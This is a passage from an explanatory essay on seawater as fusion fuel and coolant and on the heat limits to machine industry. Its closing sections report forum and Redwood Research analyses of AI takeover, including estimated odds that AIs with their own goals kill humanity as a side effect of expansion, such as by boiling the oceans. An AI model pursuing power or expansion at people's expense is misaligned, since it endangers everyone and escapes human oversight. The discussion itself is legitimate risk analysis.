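The yield per shot is still improving. NIF's researchers recently replaced a sharp-edged layer of tungsten in the capsule's shell with one whose concentration rises and falls gradually, so that less of the shell mixes with the fuel. Neutron output rose to as much as 2.2 times that of the closest earlier shot, according to *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026). *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026) reports that an upgrade that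 began this year will increase the laser energy by 20% and aims for yields of 30 million joules or more. A yield of 30 million joules would still be only a tenth of the electricity the lasers now use per shot.

The main alternative is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold the plasma away from the walls. China's EAST sustained a well-confined plasma for 1,066 seconds in 2025, and France's WEST has reached 1,337 seconds. These runs tested confinement, but a power plant would also need to produce large amounts of fusion energy. ITER, a much larger tokamak designed to do that, is still under construction in southern France (Jacobs, in *After 70 years of false starts, fusion energy is finally gaining momentum*).

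Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, may reach net fusion energy sooner. Its SPARC tokamak should release more than ten times the energy needed to heat its plasma, and in August 2026 the company expected to start it "in coming months". This comes from a post on the company's own blog, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), which argues that SPARC's new superconducting magnets were the main technical risk and now work. SPARC is a demonstration machine, so the company would still have to build a power plant afterwards.

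Helion, another American company, wants to fuse deuterium with helium-3. That reaction releases no neutrons, so all of its energy goes into charged particles and is easier to convert directly into electricity. In January 2026 the company's Polaris prototype ran on deuterium and tritium and reached 150 million °C, according to POWER's *Helion Announces Fusion Milestone, Moves Closer to Commercial Deployment*.

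Helion's schedule has slipped. It once said its first commercial plant would produce electricity by 2028, but now promises only "initial operations" that year, with full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest (Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*). The plasma physicist Timothée Nicolas calculates that a machine like Polaris probably could not make up its energy losses. Karl Lackner, another plasma physicist, doubts that the fuel's nuclei can stay much hotter than its electrons, as Helion's design requires. Helion replies that it can recover electrical energy more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and do so before the nuclei cool. This reply is hard to assess because the company publishes less of its research than its competitors.

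Nobody sold electricity from fusion in 2026, and the 2030s seem a more realistic date than 2028. The delay may not matter much for the heat limit. Nachtrieb and Smith find that the date fusion arrives hardly changes their results, since industry can grow on sunlight, uranium and fossil fuel in the meantime.

### How much deuterium the sea holds

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate the sea's fusion energy in an appendix:

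1. Seawater contains 33 grams of deuterium per cubic metre. A mole of deuterium atoms weighs 2.014 grams, so this is 16.4 moles.
2. Multiplying by 1,386 million cubic kilometres of water gives 2.3 × 10¹⁹ moles.
3. If all four reactions run, six deuterium nuclei end up as two helium-4 nuclei, two protons and two neutrons, and release 43.2 MeV. That is 7.2 MeV per deuterium nucleus, or 694 billion joules per mole.
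4. The total is 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, more than 20 million times the energy in the world's coal, oil, gas and mined uranium.

The second step uses the volume of all the water on Earth, which is about 4% more than the sea's own volume of about 1,338 million cubic kilometres. The figure of 33 grams is about 4% too low, since a cubic metre of seawater holds about 34.5 grams of deuterium at one deuterium atom per 6,400 hydrogen atoms, so the two errors cancel.

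The calculation also assumes that reactors burn the fuel completely. They would have to fuse deuterium with deuterium, the harder reaction, and then burn all the tritium and helium-3 it produces. Leaving the helium-3 unburned reduces the energy to 5.0 MeV per nucleus and the total to 1.1 × 10³¹ joules.

Industry would also have to extract every deuterium atom from the sea. The most widely used extraction process recovers about a fifth of the deuterium in the water it processes. If the depleted water went back and mixed with the rest, recovering 90% of the sea's deuterium would mean processing about 12 times the sea's volume. These assumptions make the total an upper limit, but a thousandth of it could still evaporate the ocean four times.

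### Getting deuterium out of water

Industry already extracts deuterium as heavy water, in which deuterium replaces the ordinary hydrogen. Some nuclear reactors use heavy water to slow neutrons, which lets them run on natural uranium. *Heavy Water* (Miller, 2001), a review by a chemist at Canada's state nuclear company, explains that separating deuterium from ordinary hydrogen is fairly easy. Heavy water is expensive because ordinary water contains so little of it that a plant has to process thousands of tonnes of water for each tonne it makes.

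The separation factor of a process measures how strongly deuterium collects in one substance compared with another. For example, when water evaporates at 51 °C under reduced pressure, the deuterium concentration in the remaining liquid is 1.055 times that in the vapour. Repeating this step hundreds of times in a tall column produces nearly pure heavy water, but requires boiling about 100,000 kg of water per kilogram of product.

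The Girdler sulfide process, which has produced most of the world's heavy water, gets by with much less heat. It moves deuterium between water and hydrogen sulfide gas:

1. Water flows down a tower at about 30 °C while the gas rises through it. At this temperature the separation factor is 2.33, and deuterium passes from the gas into the water.
2. Some of the enriched water goes on to the next stage. The rest flows into a tower at about 130 °C, where the factor is only 1.82, and part of its deuterium returns to the gas.
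3. The gas carries this deuterium back to the cold tower, where it enriches the incoming water.
4. Further pairs of towers bring the heavy-water content to 15 or 20%. Distillation usually does the rest.

The two factors also limit how much deuterium the plant can recover. Miller gives the maximum as one minus the ratio of the hot factor to the cold one, or 22% here. Producing a kilogram of heavy water therefore takes at least 28 cubic metres of seawater, which the plant would first have to purify. The process also uses more than 10 tonnes of steam per kilogram of heavy water, and its gas is corrosive and very poisonous.

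Electrolysis, which splits water with an electric current, has a separation factor of 5 to 10 because it releases ordinary hydrogen much faster than deuterium. It uses too much electricity to run for deuterium alone, but a plant already making hydrogen can add a column in which the hydrogen gas flows past the incoming water and transfers deuterium to it. This needs a catalyst, and for decades a thin film of water could stop it working. Canadian researchers solved the problem with a water-repellent coating that lets vapour and hydrogen through. Miller expected heavy water from such a plant to have an "unbeatable price" if anyone made hydrogen by electrolysis on a scale above about 100 MW.

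A kilogram of heavy water could release 6.9 × 10¹³ joules as fusion fuel. The table compares this with the energy needed to extract it.

| Method | Separation factor | Energy per kilogram of heavy water (billion joules) | Share of the fusion energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 1.015 to 1.055 | 240 | 0.3% |
| Electrolysis alone | 5 to 10 | 120 | 0.2% |
| Girdler sulfide | 1.8 to 2.3 | 23 | 0.03% |
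| Graphene membrane, first stage only | About 10 | 10 | 0.01% |

The last row is based on *Sieving hydrogen isotopes through two dimensional crystals* (2015), which reports that sheets of carbon one atom thick let ordinary hydrogen through about ten times as easily as deuterium, using about 0.3 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of feed water. *Scalable and efficient separation of hydrogen isotopes using graphene-based electrochemical pumping* (2017) proposes a version for industrial use. It suggests that boron nitride, which conducts protons about 50 times as well, could cut the energy by the same factor, but nobody had yet made such sheets on an industrial scale. More recent work, such as *Water Isotope Separation using Deep Learning and a Catalytically Active Ultrathin Membrane* (2024), looks at other very thin materials. Separation that uses less energy would help the makers of heavy water but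 make little difference to fusion, because even distillation uses only 0.3% of the energy in the fuel.

Fuel cost is not an obstacle either. Heavy water now sells for about $2 a gram, according to *Techno-economic Analysis of Light Isotope-enriched Elements for Lightweighting Applications* (2026). At that price, the deuterium would cost about a hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of heat.

Past output also suggests that supply could grow quickly. The Norwegian plant at Vemork, which Allied saboteurs attacked in the Second World War, was the first to produce heavy water in quantity. The United States later built large plants at Savannah River and Dana, and by about 1980 four Canadian plants were making more than 2,000 tonnes a year. Demand from new reactors then collapsed, and the last Canadian plant closed in 1997.

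Today's industry is smaller. India's seven plants can make about 400 tonnes a year, according to MarketPublishers' *Global Heavy Water Market Research Report 2026* (2026). Canada wants to build reactors that each need hundreds of tonnes of heavy water, which it no longer makes (Reevely, *Canada's plan for new Candu reactors depends on heavy water*, 2026). The United States imports its supply, though Aternium plans a $380 million plant in Delaware that would produce hydrogen and heavy water. Construction should begin in late 2027, according to WGMD's *Aternium Accepted into DE JobsFirst Permitting Accelerator*.

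Replacing all of today's energy use with fully burned deuterium would take about 9,100 tonnes of heavy water a year, four to five times what Canada made in 1980. An industry releasing 10 PW would need about 4.6 million tonnes a year. Making that much would take a large chemical industry, but the tonnage is a small fraction of the world's present steel output of nearly two billion tonnes a year.

### A cubic metre as fuel and as coolant

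Fully burning the deuterium in a cubic metre of seawater yields about 1.1 × 10¹³ joules. A cubic metre of cooling water that warms by 10 degrees carries away 4.1 × 10⁷ joules, so each cubic metre of fuel water needs about 280,000 cubic metres of cooling water.

A plant that releases 1 GW of heat would need the deuterium from 7.6 cubic metres of seawater a day. Its cooling system, which draws 24 cubic metres a second, would take in that much water in a third of a second. Even if the plant recovered only a fifth of the deuterium, it would take in enough water for a day's fuel in less than two seconds.

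Seawater can't absorb all the fusion heat from its own deuterium, even by evaporating. Evaporating a cubic metre of cold seawater takes about 2.7 × 10⁹ joules, so the deuterium in one cubic metre could supply enough heat to evaporate more than 4,000 others. The same ratio applies to the whole sea.

Exponential growth makes the difference in time much smaller than the difference in energy. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate each time by dividing a coefficient k by the growth rate. k is about 10 for their Kelvin limit, when the surface reaches the boiling point, and about 20 for deuterium, so the fuel lasts only about twice as long as it takes to reach that limit. The next table uses the lower threshold of 12 degrees and includes the ocean's delay. It assumes that fusion supplies all energy from the start, at 20 TW.

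| Growth of waste heat | Years until the surface warms by 12 degrees | Share of the sea's deuterium used by then | Years until the deuterium runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 315 | 1 part in 900,000 | 1,000 |
| 15% a year | 45 | 1 part in 4 million | 147 |
| Doubling every two years | 21 | 1 part in 6 million | 66 |
| Doubling every year | 11 | 1 part in 8 million | 34 |

At 2% growth, industry would have used the deuterium from about 1,500 cubic kilometres of water by the time much of the land became lethal. That is slightly less water than Lake Ontario holds. At faster growth, industry would have used much less deuterium by that point.

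A fusion industry would need so little water for fuel that tanker lorries could supply an inland plant. River and lake water has almost as high a proportion of deuterium as seawater. Miller gives a range from 0.0130% of hydrogen atoms in Arctic surface water to 0.0162% in the Nile, compared with about 0.0155% in the sea. The industry would still have reason to be near the sea for cooling water, and the sea's enormous stock of fuel would matter only if something else first removed the heat.

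### Lithium and uranium from seawater

A plant that burns tritium needs lithium as well as deuterium. Seawater contains much less lithium than deuterium, about 0.17 grams per cubic metre, or 230 billion tonnes across the oceans. If every lithium atom, of either isotope, yielded one tritium atom, the fuel in a cubic metre would release about 3.7 × 10¹⁰ joules. This is a three-hundredth of what the deuterium in the same water could release, but 900 times the heat the water could carry away as a coolant.

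Industry might reach the heat limit before it needed lithium from the sea. Known deposits on land contain more than 100 million tonnes of lithium, enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ joules. An industry growing by 2% a year would release 1.7 × 10²⁵ joules before the surface warmed by 12 degrees, and a faster-growing one would release less. Battery makers would also need the metal, however, and relying on lithium-6 alone would cut the energy available from lithium to roughly a tenth.

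Uranium is the other nuclear fuel in the sea, and reactors that run on it already work. A cubic metre of seawater contains only 3.3 milligrams, but the whole sea holds about 4.4 billion tonnes, some 400 times the resources on land that Nachtrieb and Smith count. The energy this uranium could supply depends on the reactor. Today's reactors split less than 1% of mined uranium. Breeder reactors, which turn the common form of uranium into plutonium and then split the plutonium, could use nearly all of it.

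| Fuel in a cubic metre of seawater | Heat released (joules) | Cubic metres of cooling water needed | Total for the whole sea (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deuterium, fully burned | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 280,000 | 1.6 × 10³¹ |
| Lithium, bred into tritium | 3.7 × 10¹⁰ | 900 | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| Uranium in breeder reactors | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 6.5 | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Uranium in today's reactors | 1.7 × 10⁶ | 0.04 | 2 × 10²⁴ |

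The last row reverses the usual relationship, because an industry running today's reactors on seawater uranium would have to extract the uranium from about 24 cubic metres of water for every cubic metre it used as coolant. It could also run out of fuel before it overheated the planet. At 2% growth, all the uranium in the sea would last a little over 200 years, about a century less than it would take to warm the surface by 12 degrees. Only an industry that doubled every year could cause that much warming before the uranium ran out, and then only just. With breeder reactors, heat would again be the limit at any of these growth rates.

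Uranium is far harder to extract from seawater than deuterium because it is so dilute. A kilogram takes at least 300,000 cubic metres of seawater. Lifting that much water by 10 metres would use about a sixth of the electricity that a present reactor could generate from the uranium, so most designs hang absorbent material in the sea and let currents bring the water to it. The usual absorbents are plastic fibres coated with amidoxime, a chemical group that binds uranium. Between 1999 and 2001, Japanese researchers moored stacks of fabric made from such fibres off the country's northern coast and recovered about a kilogram of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate. In 2025 a group at Hunan University in China reported an electrochemical method that it expected to cost about $83 per kilogram of uranium. At that cost the method would compete with mining if it held up at sea, where salt, waves and marine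 growth wear out materials that work well in a laboratory.

### Why ordinary hydrogen is not a practical fuel

The sea contains 6,400 times as much ordinary hydrogen as deuterium. The Sun fuses ordinary hydrogen, turning four nuclei into one of helium and releasing about 6.7 MeV per hydrogen nucleus, almost as much as deuterium gives. If reactors could do the same, the sea's store of fusion fuel would be about 6,000 times larger.

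Ordinary hydrogen fuses far too slowly to serve as reactor fuel. Its nucleus is a single proton, and two protons cannot form a stable nucleus. They fuse only if one turns into a neutron during their brief collision, which almost never happens. An average proton in the Sun's core takes billions of years to fuse. Deuterium already contains a neutron, so it fuses much faster, and Miller notes that a star consumes it within seconds.

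The Sun's core produces less than 300 watts per cubic metre, about as much as a compost heap, and the Sun shines brightly only because it is so large. To release 1 GW of heat at that rate, a reactor would need more than 3 million cubic metres of plasma at 15 million °C and a density of about 150 tonnes per cubic metre. The Sun's gravity confines its core under these conditions, but no magnet or laser could do the same for a volume that size.

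## Seawater as a supply of water and hydrogen

Industry needs ordinary hydrogen, which is useless as fusion fuel, to make ammonia, steel and synthetic fuels. It needs far more water for cooling and washing. Both could come from the sea for a modest amount of energy. A machine industry would not use up the sea, because nearly all the water returns to it, and waste heat would make Earth uninhabitable before the sea ran out.

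### What industry uses water for

People withdraw over 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year, about 70% of it for farming, according to the IEA's *Wired for water*. They consume nearly 1,500 of this, which does not return to the local supply, mostly because it evaporates. Industry withdrew 639 cubic kilometres in 2025. Data centres, chip plants and the power stations that serve them accounted for 3.7% of that (23.7 cubic kilometres), according to Xylem's *Watering the New Economy* (2026). Xylem, which sells water technology, expects this share of demand to more than double by 2050.

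Much of the water that data centres consume evaporates in cooling towers, which spray warm water into a stream of air. Evaporating a litre removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat. Removing 1 GW of heat this way takes about 0.4 cubic metres of water a second, compared with 24 for once-through cooling with seawater. Xylem puts consumption at 1.85 litres per kilowatt-hour for a tower running continuously. The tower takes in another 0.9 litres to flush out the minerals that evaporation leaves behind.

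Data centres can also avoid evaporating water by using dry coolers, which blow outside air over sealed pipes. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, calculates that a dry cooler works in air as warm as 40 °C if the chips can accept coolant at 45 °C. With older designs, dry cooling uses extra electricity. Water use also depends on climate. Amazon's data centres use 0.02 litres per kilowatt-hour in Stockholm and 2.85 in Jakarta, according to Le and Selvaraju in *Tech Thirst*.

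Estimates of the total vary widely. Le and Selvaraju estimate that the world's data centres consumed 222 billion litres (0.22 cubic kilometres) for cooling in 2025. Zawya's *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030* reports a United Nations University figure of 4.5 trillion litres, 20 times as much. The university's study counts the water consumed in generating the electricity, as Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026) explain in *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*. Its total equals 10 litres per kilowatt-hour. Power plants other than hydroelectric ones generally consume less than 5, so the total probably includes a lot of evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. Masanet shows that estimates for American hydropower can range from about 4 to 84 litres per kilowatt-hour depending only on accounting choices.

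Even the higher total is only 0.3% of the fresh water that people consume, but the local share can be much larger. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, took 29% of the city's water in 2021, according to *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026).

Chip plants rinse silicon wafers in ultrapure water, which is thousands of times cleaner than drinking water. Making 1,000 litres of it takes 1,400 to 1,600 litres of mains water, and an average plant can use 38,000 cubic metres a day (World Economic Forum, *The water challenge for semiconductor manufacturing*, 2024). TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, withdrew 150 million cubic metres in 2025, 81% more than in 2021, even though it recycled 86% of its process water (*2025 Climate and Nature Report*). Chip plants treat and return most of the water they take in. Their largest loss is again evaporation from cooling towers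 (Semiconductor Engineering, *How Semiconductor Fabs Use Water*).

Mines use water to separate metal from rock. A copper mill grinds ore to powder, mixes it with water and floats off the copper minerals. It typically loses about half a cubic metre of water per tonne of ore, mostly in wet waste. If the ore contains 0.6% copper, this comes to about 80 cubic metres per tonne of metal, or roughly 2 cubic kilometres a year for all the world's copper mines.

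Demand for hydrogen passed 100 million tonnes in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* (2026). Nearly all of it goes into oil refining, ammonia, methanol and iron. Demand for iron could grow a lot, because hydrogen can replace coal in stripping the oxygen from ore:

Fe₂O₃ + 3H₂ → 2Fe + 3H₂O

Reducing iron ore with hydrogen takes at least 54 kilograms of hydrogen per tonne of iron, or about 75 million tonnes a year for all the iron the world now makes from ore. The reaction turns the hydrogen back into water.

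### Desalination

When a membrane that only water can cross separates fresh water from seawater, fresh water flows into the seawater. Stopping this flow takes about 26 bar of pressure on the seawater, which is its osmotic pressure. Reverse osmosis applies a higher pressure, which forces water out of the seawater and leaves the salt behind.

The minimum energy is pressure times volume. For one cubic metre at 26 bar, this is 2.6 million joules, or 0.72 kilowatt-hours. That figure applies only if the plant extracts a tiny share of the water, because the remaining brine gets saltier and harder to separate. If the plant recovers a share R of its intake as fresh water, the minimum in kilowatt-hours per cubic metre becomes

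E = 0.72 × ln[1/(1 − R)]/R

Desalination that recovers half of the seawater as fresh water needs at least 1.0 kWh per cubic metre of fresh water. A plant that uses a single pressure throughout has to overcome the osmotic pressure of the final brine, about 52 bar, which raises the minimum to 1.4 kWh.

Desalination plants use about 2.5 to 6 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre of fresh water, including intake and treatment, according to the IEA. Saudi Arabia's Shuaiba Phase 5 plant set a record of 2.34, of which 1.7 is used to separate the salt (Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads world with 16m cubic meters of desalinated water daily*). A two-container plant in the Canary Islands uses less than 1.9, according to Aquatech's *Desalination continues to dominate security strategies*. The best plants therefore use at most about twice the theoretical minimum, which leaves little room for improvement.

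The EU Blue Economy Observatory's *Desalination* gives two figures for world desalination capacity in 2024, 91.5 and 135 million cubic metres a day. The lower figure equals 33 cubic kilometres a year, which is consistent with the IEA's statement that desalination meets less than 1% of fresh water withdrawals. Seawater plants discharge more than 150 million cubic metres of brine a day, 80% of it within 10 kilometres of a coast, according to the United Nations' *Desalination and salt production (liquid salt)*. Four Gulf states produce 55% of the brine. Brine is denser than seawater, so it sinks and can harm seabed life where it collects. The effect on the whole ocean is negligible because the fresh water eventually flows back.

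At 3 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, desalinating all the fresh water that people now withdraw would take about 1.4 TW, or 7% of world energy use. A shortage of fresh water is therefore unlikely to hold back a machine industry near a coast. Moving the water inland can take more energy than purifying it. Mines in Chile's Atacama Desert already use desalinated water, and lifting a cubic metre to a mine at 3,000 metres takes at least 8 kilowatt-hours.

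### Splitting water

In an electrolyser, hydrogen forms at the negative electrode and oxygen at the positive one:

2H₂O → 2H₂ + O₂

Making a kilogram of hydrogen by electrolysis takes 9 kilograms of water and leaves 8 kilograms of oxygen. The minimum energy needed is about 39 kilowatt-hours, and real plants use about 50. Most hydrogen now comes from natural gas and coal. Making all of today's hydrogen by electrolysis would take only 0.9 cubic kilometres of water a year but 0.57 TW of electricity. The world's electrolysers have a total capacity of just over 4 GW and could make less than 1% of today's hydrogen.

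Hydrogen made from water stores energy but is not a source of it. Making a kilogram takes 50 kilowatt-hours, of which 11 turn into heat at the electrolyser. Burning it returns at most the remaining 39 and produces the same 9 kilograms of water that were split. An industry that ran its trucks and furnaces on hydrogen from the sea would still need power stations to make it, and all the waste heat from those stations would count towards the industry's total.

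Electrolysers normally need highly purified water. In seawater, chloride can react at the positive electrode in place of water, producing chlorine compounds that corrode the equipment. Magnesium and calcium form solid deposits at the negative electrode. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *Direct seawater electrolysis for green hydrogen production* that microorganisms also degrade the cells.

Several Chinese groups are trying to use seawater directly:

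- Xie Heping's team and the manufacturer Dongfang Electric ran a system that makes 110 cubic metres of hydrogen an hour for more than 1,000 hours, according to SMM's *Dongfang Electric Corporation, in Collaboration with Academician Xie Heping's Team, Achieves Breakthrough* (2026). An earlier, smaller device ran for 3,200 hours. It had a membrane that let water vapour through but kept liquid seawater out, so it purified the water inside the electrolyser.
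- A team at the Dalian Institute of Chemical Physics reported over 2,000 hours of operation at 4.04 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre of hydrogen (FuelCellsWorks' *China hits milestone with over 2000 continuous hours of hydrogen production*). This is about 45 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, counting only the current through the cells.
- Researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology passed 1,000 hours in seawater made alkaline, and are now testing a 10 kW prototype, as Liu, Zhou and Yu report.

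These runs are short compared with a year, which has 8,760 hours, or with the life of a commercial electrolyser, which is tens of thousands of hours. The Dongfang system makes about 10 kilograms of hydrogen an hour, so meeting present demand would take more than a million such systems. *Critical progress in direct seawater electrolysis for sustainable hydrogen production* (Wang, Gao and Gao, 2026) still describes stable operation as a major barrier.

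Direct electrolysis would also save very little energy. Even if a plant used 20 litres of desalinated water per kilogram of hydrogen, producing that water by reverse osmosis would take about 0.06 kilowatt-hours, or 0.1% of the total energy used. The better argument for direct electrolysis is that it needs less equipment, which could help on a floating platform. Machine industry could make hydrogen from seawater with existing technology whether or not direct electrolysis succeeds.

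### Whether machines could use up the sea

The table shows how long, at 1,000 times present water use, industry would take to process the ocean's 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms once. The last column gives the power needed to desalinate the water at 3 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre or, for hydrogen, to split it.

| Present use, multiplied by 1,000 | Water a year (cubic kilometres) | Years to process the ocean's mass | Power (TW) |
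|---|---|---|---|
| All fresh water withdrawals | 4 million | 350 | 1,400 |
| Industrial withdrawals | 640,000 | 2,200 | 220 |
| Data centres, chip plants and their power | 24,000 | 59,000 | 8 |
| Hydrogen, all from electrolysis | 900 | 1.6 million | 570 |

The 350 years in the first row is based mostly on water for farming, which machines do not need. Processing the water would not use it up, because cooling water flows back to the sea, and water that evaporates falls as rain after an average of about nine days. Hydrogen turns back into water when it burns or strips oxygen from iron ore.

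Little water would stay inside the machines. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a 100 MW data centre takes at most 1.5 million litres. If an industry 1,000 times as large as today's consisted entirely of such data centres, their loops would hold about 300 cubic kilometres, less than a four-millionth of the sea.

Heat would become a problem much earlier, since energy use that also grew 1,000-fold would cause far more than 12 degrees of warming. The 570 TW in the table for hydrogen production alone would eventually warm the surface by about 1 degree, or by 3 degrees if the electricity came from fusion plants with one-third efficiency.

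Even with exponential growth, the sea's surface would warm substantially long before industry used up the water. Suppose that industry made all its hydrogen by electrolysis, that production and energy use both grew by 15% a year, and that none of the water returned to the sea. The sea would last well over a century, but its surface would warm by 12 degrees after about 45 years, when industry would have split less than one part in 200,000 of the water.

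### Removing water for good

Some uses take water out of circulation. Cement binds about a quarter of its own mass in water as it hardens, or roughly one cubic kilometre a year worldwide. At 1,000 times that rate, construction would need more than a million years to bind all the water in the oceans. Hydrogen that leaks into the air mostly turns back into water within a few years. A much hotter atmosphere would lose hydrogen to space faster, but the loss would still take a very long time.

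Industry could also ship hydrogen off the planet, for example as rocket propellant. Removing 1% of the sea's water over 1,000 years, which would lower sea level by about 37 metres, would mean exporting 1.6 trillion tonnes of hydrogen a year, roughly 16,000 times present production. At 100 tonnes per flight, this would take about 500 launches a second.

Splitting the water would take 8.9 PW of electricity, and lifting the hydrogen out of Earth's gravity would take at least another 3.1 PW. Most of this energy would leave with the cargo, but the electrolysers alone would release 1.9 PW of heat, enough to warm the surface by more than 3 degrees. If fusion plants with an efficiency of one-third supplied the power, they would add 24 PW of heat, which is more than most modelled thresholds for a runaway greenhouse. A space industry could probably get its water with less energy from icy asteroids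 and moons, where gravity is much weaker.

The oxygen left behind would become a problem even sooner. Exporting the hydrogen from only 0.1% of the sea would double the oxygen in the air and raise its share from 21% to about 35%, which would make fires much harder to stop. Industry could export the oxygen too, but at a rate of 1% of the sea in 1,000 years, doing so would raise the minimum launch power from 3.1 to 28 PW.

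## Whether machine industry would build at sea, and how much faster it would grow

Machine industry would have good reasons to build along coasts, but seawater cooling would probably raise a fast-growing industry's growth rate by only 6 to 9%, too little to cancel the delay the ocean causes. Fuel from the sea matters even less, because industry could make Earth uninhabitable using coal, ordinary rock or the deuterium in lakes.

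### The argument for building at sea

Foyle, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, expects the AI systems that expand most aggressively to become the most common, as fast-growing organisms do. They would need dense, reliable power, which Foyle takes to be nuclear, and somewhere to put its heat. Once they used petawatts, the ice caps would melt, and the oceans would probably be the most attractive place for the machines because the water can absorb so much heat.

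The comparison with evolution holds only if many AI systems compete and nobody can restrain the fastest. The cooling argument is sounder, but coasts alone could not cool an industry that produced 10 PW of heat. Releasing that much heat would take 250 million square kilometres of water one degree warmer than normal, or about 70% of the ocean's surface. The continental shelves cover only about 27 million square kilometres and would release 5.4 PW if all their water were 5 degrees warmer. An industry producing more heat than that would have to spread into the open sea, pump up deep water or build inland.

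### How much time an overheated Earth would save

In *Eli's shortform feed*, Eli Tyre asked LessWrong readers what model lies behind the claim that advanced AIs might boil the oceans. Thomas Kwa estimated that molecular machines could use 10 kW per kilogram. Sixteen kilograms of them for each of ten billion people would release 1.6 PW, which Kwa thought was enough to melt the polar ice caps. With the feedback parameter used here, that much heat would eventually warm the surface by nearly 3 degrees. Kwa thought boiling the oceans would take "a couple more orders of magnitude", or around 160 PW, which is close to the 220 PW that the balance equation gives for a surface at 100 °C. But Kwa doubted that AIs would want to do it.

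Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied in the same thread that fusion could supply the energy, but an expanding civilisation would gain little by using it on Earth. Greenblatt expects such a civilisation to move into space soon anyway and build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Boiling the oceans first would save several years at most, and more likely a few days, so it would make sense only for AIs that were in a conflict or were both very ambitious and impatient.

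A rough calculation shows why the estimates range so widely. Suppose an industry doubles every year and has reached 1 PW, enough to eventually warm the surface by 1.8 degrees. It could keep growing on Earth to 44 PW, by which point the surface would have warmed by 12 degrees, or it could cap its heat on Earth at 1 PW and grow only in space. Growing from 1 PW to 44 PW takes about 5.5 doublings. If factories in space also doubled every year, moving the growth there would cause almost no delay. If they took two years to double, the industry would reach 44 PW about 5.5 years later than it would have on Earth.

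Nobody knows how fast factories in space could double. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* questions forecasts in which swarms of them appear within a few years of AI automating its own research, and argues for examining more closely what building a swarm would take.

Launching everything from Earth would be very slow. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) gives masses for present-day solar panels and lightweight radiators that add up to about 23 kilograms per kilowatt. For 1 PW, these parts alone would weigh 23 billion tonnes and fill more than 150 million flights of SpaceX's Starship rocket. The fuel would release about as much heat as 12 years of present world energy use. An industry of this size could supply that much energy, but so many flights would be hard to arrange. Industry would probably have to make most of its space equipment from lunar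 or asteroid material, and it would need time to learn how.

The longer that took, the more an impatient AI would gain from using Earth fully. In the long run, though, the larger gains are in space. In a podcast conversation with Wiblin, Carl Shulman, who studies how advanced AI could change the economy, estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as Earth does, which is room for another 31 doublings.

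### Rivalry, and whether AIs would spare Earth

Competition could make overheating likely even if every competitor preferred a cooler planet. If industries doubled every year, one that paused for a year would end up half the size of a rival that didn't. It would bear the whole loss but share the benefit of less heat with everyone. *On Eating the Sun* similarly distinguishes coordinated from uncoordinated development. A coordinated civilisation would still want new technology quickly, but it could act like a single agent that plans ahead and avoids decisions that are hard to reverse.

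Damage to the machines themselves would give little reason to stop. Twelve degrees of warming would lower the efficiency limit of a nuclear plant with steam at 560 kelvin from about 46% to 44%, reducing its electricity output by 5%. Storms and rising seas would do more harm, mainly on coasts, but a growing industry could rebuild elsewhere.

People's fate would then depend on how much the AIs cared about them. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt considers a future in which AIs with goals of their own have seized nearly all power. If nothing gave them a reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a side effect of industrial expansion. Greenblatt lists two possible ways this could happen: boiling the oceans and taking the living world apart for energy and materials.

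Keeping people alive would be cheap, however. Greenblatt estimates that it would slow the expansion by less than a month, or very likely by less than a year, and cost under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. The notes give these rough probabilities, all of which assume that a takeover has happened:

- The AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive: 85%. The motive might be their own or come from trade with others who care.
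- Such a small motive is not enough, because the AIs are impatient, locked in an industrial race or simply never get round to it: 20%.
- Industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity: 25%, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

These are one person's guesses, and Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort". They are also based on a lower standard than a habitable Earth, since AIs that cared a little might keep people in a shelter while boiling the oceans outside. Greenblatt expects preserving Earth to take more resources than that, though still under a billionth of what the AIs have.

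Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that AIs would not be likely to spare Earth's sunlight just because they would lose little by doing so. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he calculates that AIs that collected all of the Sun's output would give up about one part in 2 billion of it. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of a $170 billion fortune, and notes that Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who asks.

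A reader makes a related objection in a comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*: a billionth of everything the AIs could reach might still be a whole galaxy, and an AI that only slightly preferred a living Earth would rather have the galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents doesn't spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answers that this describes a slight preference, whereas slight caring in the notes means being willing to give up about a billionth of one's resources, as people do when they give up a little to leave others alone.

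Their disagreement is about what values training would give an AI, which calculations about heat can't settle. The climate depends more on how much growing time the AI would have to give up. Even an AI that would give up a month of growth for people's sake might not give up five years, so Earth would be safest if industry could grow about as fast in space as on the ground.

### Coast, open sea, dry land and orbit

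Forethought compares the cost of data centres on land and in orbit. On land, building 1 GW of computing and running it for five years costs $37 to 43 billion, of which computing hardware accounts for $25.6 billion and cooling for about $3 billion. In orbit, the total would be about $48 billion if launches cost $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30 billion at $50. Launches now cost about $1,500 per kilogram.

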